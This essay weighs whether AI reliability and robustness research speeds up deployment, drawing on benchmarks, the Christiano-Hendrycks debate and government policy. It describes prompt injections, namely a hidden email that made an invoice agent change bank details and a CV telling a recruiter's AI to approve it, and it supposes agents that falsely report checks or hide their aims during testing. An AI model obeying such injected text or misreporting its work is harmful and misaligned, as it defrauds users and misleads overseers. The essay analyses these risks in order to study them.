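# Does making AI reliable and robust speed up its deployment and development?

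## What reliability, robustness and honesty mean, and how they bear on deployment

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to state falsehoods, harder to manipulate, and more consistent over long tasks. Businesses look for the same qualities before they buy an AI system or let it work unsupervised. By making AI easier to sell and trust, this research may have the side effect of speeding up deployment and attracting money to build stronger models. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether this happens and how concerning it would be.

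Suppose a firm gets several hundred invoices a month by email. An AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) could open each email, check the invoice against the order, enter it in the books and schedule the payment. The firm has tried one, and it handles most invoices correctly. But it sometimes enters a figure that isn't on the invoice. And when the IT department sent a test email telling the agent, in white text on a white background, to change a supplier's bank details, the agent changed them. So the firm still has a clerk process its invoices instead of the agent.

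Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work but can CFOs trust it* describes a survey in which 86% of chief financial officers said their teams had encountered inaccurate or hallucinated data when using AI.

### What a system can do, and how dependably it does it

The agent in this story has the capability to process invoices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. The agent lacks reliability, which is how dependably a system uses its capabilities across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over long tasks.

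*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how often AI models can get a bookkeeping task right at least once and how often they get it right every time. Accountants wrote 160 tasks set in ten made-up companies, some of them about posting vendor bills and invoices, and nine leading models of mid-2026 tried each task eight times. The best model got 21.5% of the tasks, or about 34, right at least once. A different model did best at getting tasks right all eight times, with 2.6%, or about four tasks. Most of these tasks are harder than entering one invoice, since the average task requires seven or eight files, and newer models may well do better. Still, a firm that hands over its books can't rely on a model that is right once in eight tries, because it can't pick out the correct run.

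Two AI agents can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. If each gets 80% of invoices right, their errors may still differ in how predictable they are. A firm can send invoices in foreign currencies to a clerk if one agent always fails on those, but if the other fails on a different fifth every week, the clerk has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) accept in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the distinction between reliability and capability disappears at perfect accuracy, since a system that got everything right would also be consistent, but they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic work.

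Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply a requirement from older branches of engineering to AI. A claim that a system is reliable is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. When the developer updates the model, or the firm using it changes a prompt or a tool, some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

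### Honesty and hallucination

A hallucination, such as the invented invoice figure, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations can be honest or dishonest, because a model is honest when it reports what it internally represents as true, even if that is false. An agent that misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 and enters the 8 is wrong but honest. It would be dishonest if it failed to open the attachment, registered the failure internally, and then reported that it had checked the invoice. Truthfulness, or saying true things, requires accuracy and calibration (stated confidence that matches how often the system is right) as well as honesty.

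A model can report a false figure because of a mechanical error. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on 710 sets of accounting records and found cases in which a model entered the right amounts in the right accounts but then reported a balance sheet that did not follow from them. The best model's balance sheet was exactly right 46% of the time. When an ordinary ledger program calculated the discrepancies and returned them to the model, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at spotting contradictions in the documents. The gain in exact balance sheets came from software outside the model, so it is not evidence of greater honesty.

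The most useful thing an agent can do for a firm may be to stop when it should. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or passes the case to a person instead of inventing a conclusion. For example, an agent that flags a smudged invoice takes up a minute of a clerk's time.

### Robustness, jailbreaks and prompt injection

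Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats it as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, which seems right because an agent built to defraud suppliers could be very robust.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections normally differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. A third party hides instructions in content that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system obeys the attacker. Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers any attack that exploits the combining of untrusted input with a prompt from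 a more trusted party, and that input can include text the user types. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve it. It reserves "indirect" for third-party attacks, which are the kind that worries the firm with the invoices.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It takes in all its text together and predicts what comes next, so a sentence in a CV can steer the prediction just as the recruiter's instructions can. David C thinks there is a good chance that this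 vulnerability will never be fully fixed. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The invoice agent as described breaks this rule, because it can schedule payments while reading emails from strangers, whom the firm would not let schedule payments themselves.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

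Rabanser and colleagues drew on how the aviation, nuclear power and car industries judge reliability to define four dimensions of it for AI agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They scored 15 models from 0 to 1 on each dimension, using general assistant tasks and a simulated airline help desk, and ran every task five times.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time it is given the same task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. Other scores measure whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order, which matters to auditors, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

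To measure robustness, the researchers divided accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and capped the result at 1. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The tests left out deliberate attacks, so they measured a narrower kind of robustness than the one defined above, and a high score is not evidence that an agent would ignore the white-on-white email.

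Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Calibration alone is not enough. An agent that gives 70% confidence to every invoice and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which invoices to check. The agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score reflects both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always gives 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that gives 95% to its correct entries and 30% to its wrong ones scores 0.97.

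Safety here has the narrow sense of how often an agent breaks a rule of its job, such as checking a customer's identity, combined with how much harm the breach does. To calculate the score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of a breach, then subtract the result from 1. Severity ranges from 0.25 for the mildest kind of breach to 1 for the worst. An agent that wired money to a fraudster on one task in a hundred would still score 0.99. For this reason, they leave safety out of their overall average and consider any decline in it separately. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

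### Three decisions that unreliability can block

Deployment means a developer releasing a system for use. Adoption means people and organisations using the released system, and includes how much they let it do. Before an agent can pay a firm's invoices unsupervised, the developer has to release it, and the firm has to buy it and let it act without review. Different faults hinder each of these steps.

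Misuse is probably the biggest concern when a developer decides whether to release a model. A developer may hold back a model that any user can jailbreak into giving dangerous help, even if it does ordinary work such as bookkeeping reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

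A buyer can tolerate a fair number of errors if a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why AI coding assistants spread so widely despite imperfect reliability. An inconsistent suggestion does little more than annoy the programmer.

When nobody reviews an agent's work, its output is the final action. The same researchers judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The firm's two worries, the invented figure and the hidden text, apply mainly to unreviewed work. In early 2026, the research company Forrester surveyed 1,279 people with a say in their organisations' finances, in a study branded by the payments company Airwallex. On average, AI supported 63% of core finance workflows for simple or pre-configured tasks, while 11% of workflows ran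 autonomously with minimal human input. Possible reasons for the difference include unreliability, law, habit and old software.

Better reliability therefore does not necessarily increase sales. A firm that already pays for an agent might stop checking its work without buying more.

### The disputed chain

The argument that reliability research speeds up AI has four links:

1. The research makes AI systems more reliable, in a broad sense that takes in robustness and honesty.
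2. The improvement removes a real barrier to release, purchase or unattended use.
3. Use and revenue grow.
4. The money, or the attention that comes with success, brings more powerful AI sooner.

All four links have to hold, and each could fail separately. Researchers might raise a reliability score without changing how systems behave at work. Price or regulation might be the main barrier to deployment. Customers might drop their checks and spend no more than before. Or investors might already be supplying all the money that developers can use. The middle of the chain has some support from expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a large rise in commercial deployment since January 2025 to better reliability, but adds that leading agents are still unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts. Much else about AI improved over the same period, so the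 size of reliability's effect is uncertain.

Reliability research may also speed up development directly, without relying on customer demand. Rabanser and colleagues expect the systematic study of reliability to accelerate model development, because developers who know where agents fail can build more capable ones. When research aimed at safety unintentionally improves capabilities, the gain is called a capability externality. Some people also use the term for gains in commercial value.

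Some people think that making AI more reliable speeds up its deployment and, in turn, its development, which leaves less time to learn how to control very powerful systems. They regard this as a serious cost. Others reply that people will use AI in any case, and that the purpose of the work is to give them dependable systems. Still others see some value in unreliability, because it makes firms hold back and gives the public small, visible failures to learn from. They fear that the research will remove both benefits.

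## The view that reliability work speeds up dangerous AI

People who see faster deployment as a drawback usually expect developers to build AI systems far more capable than people, and fear that such a system could pursue its own goals and resist correction. Nobody yet knows how to rule that out, and in their view faster progress leaves less time to learn how.

### The case, premise by premise

The firm with the invoices would let the agent handle its payments if the agent stopped making up figures and following instructions in strangers' emails. Many other firms are probably in the same position, so these errors hold back a lot of spending on AI agents.

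Safety researchers may be unusually good at removing those errors. They have spent years studying why models state falsehoods, ignore instructions and give in to manipulation. Many helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that companies almost instantly put any advance in making AI do what people want into their products and their own programming tools. He argues that even research into a model's inner workings helps developers build faster, because they better understand what they are building. He concludes that advances in safety "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time until very powerful AI exists.

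Sales then pay for more computing power, and one company's success pushes its rivals to spend more. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a similar sequence in which AI that seems safe attracts funding, the funding speeds up progress, and a catastrophe comes earlier.

The last premise is that fixing today's errors does little to prevent deliberate misbehaviour by much stronger systems. An agent that misreads a 3 as an 8 has failed at its task, while a system that hid its aims during testing would be succeeding at a different one. Training that reduces misreadings doesn't show that a system has no hidden aims, and it might make such aims harder to notice, because the system would look dependable until it acted on them.

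These premises, and the assumption that extra time would help, are empirical claims, so evidence could in principle count against each of them.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Errors hold back valuable uses | Error rates fall a long way, and customers neither buy more nor check less |
| Safety researchers speed up the removal of errors | Commercial teams find the same fixes just as soon without them |
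| Extra revenue and competition bring powerful AI sooner | Spending on stronger models does not follow revenue, for example because investors already fund all the chips that developers can get |
| Fixing today's errors does little against deliberate misbehaviour | The same methods also prevent or expose deception in models that researchers have trained to deceive |
| Extra time makes powerful AI safer | Safety research makes little progress until strong models exist to study |

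Critch himself doubts the last of these in some cases. He suggests that if the world waits too long, computing hardware could pile up and a newly invented system could abruptly take advantage of it. He was also happy that OpenAI released its GPT-4 model quickly, because the release helped the public come to grips with AI. The argument also involves a value judgement about how much delay is worth when it makes useful products arrive later.

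### Hendrycks's rule

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has drawn a rule for researchers from this worry. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) base it on the fact that a team can raise a safety score in two ways. For example, a team that wants a model to get better at flagging inputs unlike anything in its training can improve that skill alone, or it can make the whole model more intelligent, which improves flagging along with everything else. The more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

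Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure general capabilities as well as safety, and to show that safety has improved relative to capabilities. They suggest that researchers who want to be more careful avoid raising general capabilities at all.

Hendrycks defended the stricter rule in January 2023, in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. He wrote that some teams working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) were substantially speeding up dangerous AI. His example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. He thought it had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and so drawn Google and many billions of dollars into the race.

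He agreed that the real goal is a better ratio of safety to capability, but he objected to using the ratio to choose projects. A researcher who does so has to estimate a project's effects on both safety and capability, and both are uncertain. Her employer profits from capability, competitors are close behind, and she would like to believe that her own project is worthwhile, so her mistakes will tend to favour going ahead. The stricter rule, which is to drop any method that noticeably raises general capability, leaves her less to estimate. Judges refuse all gifts for a similar reason, rather than deciding whether each one would sway them.

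This reasoning seems strongest inside AI companies, where the incentives are largest. It has less force for an academic with nothing to sell. The rule also doesn't eliminate motivated reasoning, since a researcher can still choose to report the benchmarks that her method leaves unchanged. And it forbids some worthwhile research that would make AI much safer but only slightly more capable. Christiano's reply starts from this last drawback.

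### Whether the commercial effect is small

Hendrycks accepts that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, so even a pure safety improvement could bring the danger closer. But he considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He adds that the same reasoning would count against discussing AI catastrophe in public, since that may also attract investment, and he thinks nobody should keep quiet about the risk for that reason.

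This is hard to reconcile with what he says about ChatGPT, though the two don't formally contradict each other. Hendrycks counts following clear instructions and being helpful as general capabilities, so on his definitions InstructGPT was capability work and is not evidence about the commercial effect of safety. But the harm he describes came through the market, when a product became popular, a rival became alarmed, and investment rose sharply. Investors would presumably respond in much the same way to an agent that firms could trust with their payments, whether or not its reasoning scores had improved.

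The two claims are consistent only if pure safety improvements unlock far less money than improvements in helpfulness do. That may be true, but Hendrycks offered no estimate. Suppose researchers find a defense against prompt injection that makes agents ignore hidden instructions but doesn't change how well they code or reason. The defense passes Hendrycks's rule, and it removes one of the two reasons why the firm still has a clerk process its invoices. The rule excludes research that makes models more intelligent, but it allows research that makes them easier to sell, which should also worry anyone who accepts the acceleration argument.

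### Removing the last reason to wait

Other versions of the argument focus on the decision to release a system. Suppose a developer will release a model if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%. The public might accept only a tiny fraction of that risk, but the developer tolerates more because most of the loss would fall on other people. Its new model has a 20% risk, so the developer doesn't release it. Then safety research cuts the risk to 4%, and the developer does. The research has made the model five times safer, but because it led to the release, the chance that releasing the model will cause a catastrophe has risen from zero to 4%.

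The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the developer holding the model back at 20%. If the developer would have released it anyway, the same research removes four fifths of the danger.

Each fix reduces the eventual harm if stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones, only worse. But stronger systems may suddenly fail in ways that weaker ones never did, in which case the clean record from fixing the weaker ones creates misplaced confidence in the next model. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work could create a false perception of safety. They replied that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, though the field should be on guard later. Their reply is weaker now than it was in 2022, because the leading developers now employ safety teams and publicise their safeguards.

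Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a general form of the argument. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see them and are unlikely to allow deployment until they are solved. Other problems are too obscure for leaders to see, so they may deploy AI with these illegible problems unsolved. Solving the legible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

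Several people who replied to Dai doubt that leaders would hold back at all. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Another argues that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down just because the document setting out how its Claude models should behave was poor, so improving the document makes the models safer without making them arrive any sooner.

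Dai responds by narrowing the claim to the problems that actually hold up deployment. This version is harder to dismiss, but it requires checking each problem separately. Hallucination, prompt injection and jailbreaks are plausible candidates because customers and developers already have reasons to act on them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason for concern in the first reply. He worries less about false confidence than about methods that solve visible problems while making hidden ones worse, and RLHF is his main example. If he is right, the research would do harm even if it did not speed up deployment.

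### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend who cares about her should refuse.

They argue that the same goes for AI if three things are true. The first is that a serious failure, meaning one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise the expected level of power at which the first such failure happens. The argument doesn't require safety measures to attract money or speed up AI development or deployment, although they could also have those effects.

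The philosophers expect three kinds of reply. The first is that safety may improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas destruction takes no precision. The second is that we could soften the fall. They concede a little here, because handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so they could be worth having even if she gets higher. The third concerns what happens after the first failure, such as what people might learn from it. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too.

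The argument depends largely on failure being certain. Suppose a low fall causes 10 units of harm and a high one causes 100. Without chalk, the climber is certain to fall and suffer 10 units of harm. Chalk makes her better off only if it cuts her chance of falling to less than one in ten. That standard is demanding, which supports the philosophers' case, but good safety work might meet it.

The comparison also assumes that the climber gives up after a low fall. If she borrows chalk from someone else and starts again, refusing to give her chalk has done her little good. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they leave open which premise to reject.

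### Stopping research, or making everyone use it

Some people accept the conclusion and want most current safety research to stop. They argue that today's failures are obvious and manageable, that fixing them will leave only failures nobody can anticipate, and that AI companies get the fixes for free.

A rough head count is evidence against this view. If ten people work on capabilities for every one working on safety, and all are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up progress by at most 10%. Safety researchers who advance capabilities only by accident should add less than that. Stopping their research would give up nearly all progress on safety to avoid that small acceleration. That makes sense only if current safety research is almost useless for stronger systems, or if its fixes attract far more investment in AI than the head count implies.

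*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) describes a different mechanism by which safety research could raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". The paper argues that when researchers show a new safeguard is needed and no law requires it, cautious developers adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. Better models attract more investment and help to build their own successors, so a small lead grows and a reckless developer ends up in front. If safety research were weaker, the gap would be smaller and cautious developers could still compete. Strong regulation alongside strong research would make every developer comply. The paper therefore proposes more money for lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research.

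In the acceleration argument, safety work helps a company grow, but in this argument it holds the company back. Both could be true for different kinds of work, since a month of extra testing delays a release, while a fix for prompt injection wins customers. The 2026 post describes the claim that cautious developers move more slowly as its weakest premise, and notes that businesses might prefer safer suppliers, for example to avoid data leaks.

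In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) considers the idea that these efforts slow safety-minded developers "somewhat falsified" now that Anthropic has taken the lead. He still lists capability externalities as a serious risk. He puts the chance that AI safety efforts have done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, a figure he says he holds loosely. Anthropic's lead could have many causes, but if a reputation for dependable models helped it win customers, its success is evidence against the 2026 post and for the acceleration argument.

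## The view that safer deployment is the purpose of the work

Many people who defend reliability research accept that it helps companies sell AI. Some expect companies to deploy AI whatever safety researchers do, so they want researchers to make it dependable. Others welcome wider use, partly for its benefits and partly because customers who want dependable AI will pay for safety work. Someone who wishes nobody would build powerful AI could still want existing AI to be dependable, but would be unlikely to welcome its wider use.

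### Christiano's cost-benefit case

In the January 2023 exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano expected robustness research to have a larger commercial effect than Hendrycks did. He called unreliability "a major blocker to many applications", so he thought any robustness research that works on real products makes them more valuable. He thought the same of honesty research, which Hendrycks considered free of capability externalities. Christiano saw AI systems' confident falsehoods as a major obstacle to many uses, including any deployment by Google.

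He still thought researchers should do the work, because avoiding it would mean giving up realistic routes to safety for small delays in adoption, which he thought was clearly worse. He suggested scoring a project by its safety progress minus X times the amount by which it brings powerful AI forward, where X reflects how much a person values delay. If units of safety and capability take similar labour to discover, he preferred ten units of safety with one of capability to one unit of safety with none. If a unit of capability counts as a unit of acceleration, the first option scores 10 − X and the second scores 1. The first is therefore better when X is below 9, meaning that a unit of acceleration does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good.

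Christiano also estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether their work also advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because each extra researcher adds less than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. If powerful AI would otherwise take ten years, a 1% speedup would bring it forward by about five weeks. Christiano called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

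The estimate counts researchers' labour, but the acceleration argument is mainly about money. If progress depends heavily on computing power, safety research might speed it up most by helping companies earn the money to buy more computing power.

Christiano responded to the example of ChatGPT by arguing that people should blame its release. OpenAI generated a lot of hype by offering the chatbot to everyone at its own expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano wanted people to object when a company generates hype for its own advantage, but not to object to the research that makes products viable. How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is also disputed. Anthropic now sells assistants to businesses, which weakens Christiano's example, because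 holding one back only delayed the commercial effect.

Some alignment researchers object to speeding up AI in exchange for progress on safety, even at a good rate, because some safety research can't be done in parallel. Suppose learning to align a very powerful system takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step has to wait for the one before. A project that completes 50 person-years of the divisible work and brings powerful AI a year closer seems worthwhile, but it leaves a year less for the long chains, and hiring more people can't make up for that. On Christiano's figures the loss would be weeks, which would matter only if the chains were going to finish just before powerful AI arrived. The objection therefore depends on his having badly underestimated the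 acceleration.

His defence doesn't cover everything that companies call safety work. He opposed building bigger models sooner to study their dangers, because that deliberately advances capabilities and researchers can do most of the same work later. He also rejected the common claim that more capable AI is automatically safer. A smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war through a misunderstanding, but he was most worried about systems that try to cause harm, and weak systems would fail at that anyway. He cared about how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability.

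### How much of deployment is inevitable

Politicians often make a simpler argument. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), Britain's technology secretary at the time said that pausing AI would let others exploit the technology according to their own interests and values. She concluded that Britain had to shape AI or be left at its mercy.

Someone will very likely deploy capable AI. Several companies are competing to do so. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, pointed out in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't take it back.

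It is less clear that any particular developer has to deploy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will adopt other measures to pace development only if the whole industry does. That may be a sensible policy for a company with close rivals, but it is a choice, and Anthropic chose differently when it kept its early assistant for research.

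People's choices also affect when AI is deployed. Christiano's argument assumes this, since he accepts that avoiding reliability work would delay adoption a little. His argument requires only that the delay be worth less than the safety researchers would give up, so it doesn't depend on deployment being inevitable.

The weakest claim is that AI will act with a fixed amount of autonomy whatever researchers do. The firm with the invoices may soon find an agent built into its accounting software, even if it doesn't want one. But it can still decide whether the agent may schedule payments without a clerk, and so far it has decided against this. The Forrester survey suggests that many firms set similar limits. Governments may set limits too. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must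 always retain control over AI systems. One of his proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

The argument from inevitability is partly circular. A researcher might say that agents will soon make payments unsupervised, so she should protect them against hidden instructions. But her protection would help persuade firms to let their agents work unsupervised.

The circularity matters less for firms that are careless or that competitors have pushed into dropping their checks. These firms would let the agent make payments anyway, so her work simply prevents some thefts. For cautious firms, her work also changes how they use the agent, and total harm can rise if use grows faster than the harm per use falls. The value of her work therefore depends on how many firms of each kind there are, which cannot be inferred from the claim that AI is coming anyway.

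### Adoption as a benefit

The side effect that worries Hendrycks gives governments that want people to use more AI a reason to fund the research. The Trump administration said in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that economic growth comes from the uses of technology. It identified slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck to realising AI's potential. It blamed distrust, lack of understanding, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards, and called for a "try-first" culture across American industry. *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reprints much of the plan with comments by CNAS researchers.

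The plan also has a section on robustness, control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. To change that, the administration recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and an event at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. LawAI, a group that works on AI law, welcomed the interpretability proposals because it thought they were likely to help make the most advanced AI more secure. Caleb Withers of CNAS hoped defence agencies would signal to developers that they want interpretable, controllable and robust systems.

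People who want more AI in the armed forces and people who fear losing control of AI can support the same research, but they would disagree about what should happen if it succeeds. The administration would use AI in more life-and-death decisions, and someone who fears that powerful systems could have hidden aims might think those are the worst decisions to use them for.

Janet Egan, another researcher at the think tank, gives enthusiasts a reason to want safety even if it requires some sacrifice. She writes that a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and that public support for AI is already fragile. If she is right, preventing a disaster keeps adoption going, and safety research affects deployment more in the long run than it affects this year's sales.

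British policy links safety to adoption even more directly. Kendall argued that the countries that adopt a new general-purpose technology most widely and deeply gain the most from it. She wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and called trust in AI and knowing that tools are reliable "absolutely critical to adoption". The government therefore supports AI assurance, the business of measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the results. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which was written to promote the industry, AI assurance contributed about £1 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption.

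The government's fund for new assurance methods is a modest £11 million, compared with more than £200 million for the adoption package that Kendall announced. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports that a £10.5 million investment in a national centre is a central part of the assurance fund. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office cited a further £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. That sum covers much besides AI safety, but the government justified it by the danger of attacks rather than the need to sell AI to more firms. Concern about attacks may raise more public money for safety than the wish for adoption does.

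Companies that sell AI also say that safety helps sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that his company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". He has an interest in saying so, since it reassures both customers and people who worry that Anthropic has become too commercial. But Anthropic sells to businesses, so it is well placed to know what they ask for.

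Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in start-ups that make safety tools, so he profits if others share his view. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI to air travel, where decades of safety work made billions of passengers willing to board, and to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible. Both comparisons support the claim that safety increases use. They are weak evidence on whether more use is good when a product might become dangerous in new ways as it improves, because safer airliners don't fund the development of airliners that could take control away from people.

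In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, the research organisation Apart argues for start-ups. It contrasts more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with about $250 million for AI safety, and proposes closing the gap by selling safety products. A reader objected that the $67 billion must already include a great deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring. Apart replied that this was completely right, and that reliability and security already get a healthy priority in commercial AI.

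That concession weakens both sides' arguments. If companies would fix an error soon anyway, a safety researcher who fixes it first prevents little harm and speeds up adoption only slightly. Her work makes the most difference, for better or worse, where companies would have been slow to find a solution themselves.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, and for any performance lost by aligning it. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, but nobody will align a system if doing so makes it useless.

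*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from 2024, argues that the alignment tax could be less than zero. Some techniques might make a system both safer and more capable, so companies with no interest in safety would adopt them to keep up with their rivals. In the best case the post imagines, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve performance so much that anyone trying to build human-level AI would have to use it. The commercial value of safety research, which the acceleration argument treats as a problem, would then be the reason reckless developers apply it.

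The main example is RLHF. According to the post, this training made GPT-4 far more useful and far more aligned, and every leading developer has adopted it. The post also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers found that alignment training made large models more capable, but cost models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) some capability. So the tax may shrink or reverse as models grow, at least for this kind of training.

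The post also reports that about 70% of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some chance of advancing capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities. Hendrycks's stricter rule was therefore less popular in the field than its members assumed, but the survey doesn't show whether the majority is right. Researchers whose own projects advance capabilities as a side effect also have reason to hope that such projects are acceptable.

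One reader of the post doubted that RLHF has a negative tax. RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless. If developers told the people rating its outputs to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be no less capable, and perhaps more, since users often complain about refusals. On this view, the benefit comes from training for helpfulness, and training for harmlessness still makes the model somewhat less useful. The post's defenders reply that the training changes far more than whether a model refuses. That is true, but it shows only that the two kinds of training are commercially worthwhile together. A careless company could still train for helpfulness alone.

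Another reader pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean the average effect of alignment research on how useful AI is, which may well be positive for business, or how much harder it is to build a safe system of transformative power than a dangerous one. Research could improve every current product without reducing this extra difficulty, which is what would tempt a company in a race to cut corners. The post's defenders agreed that useful alignment research does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but said they hoped for techniques powerful enough to do that too, which nobody has yet found.

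There is a commercial interest here too. Rosenblatt, who defended the idea in the comments, is the chief executive of AE Studio, which does its own alignment research. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio tells policymakers and investors that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge.

### Failures that customers cannot see

The main objection to relying on customers to make AI safer is that they pay to fix only the failures they notice. A firm that uses an agent to process invoices will pay for one that doesn't invent figures. But the firm cannot tell that a model would behave differently if it were more powerful, and has little reason to pay for a fix.

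Even a firm that knew about such a danger would spend too little on removing it, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose a hidden fault has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage worldwide. Removing it is worth £1 million a year to the world. If the firm is worth £5 million and can't lose more than that, removing the fault is worth only £5 a year to it.

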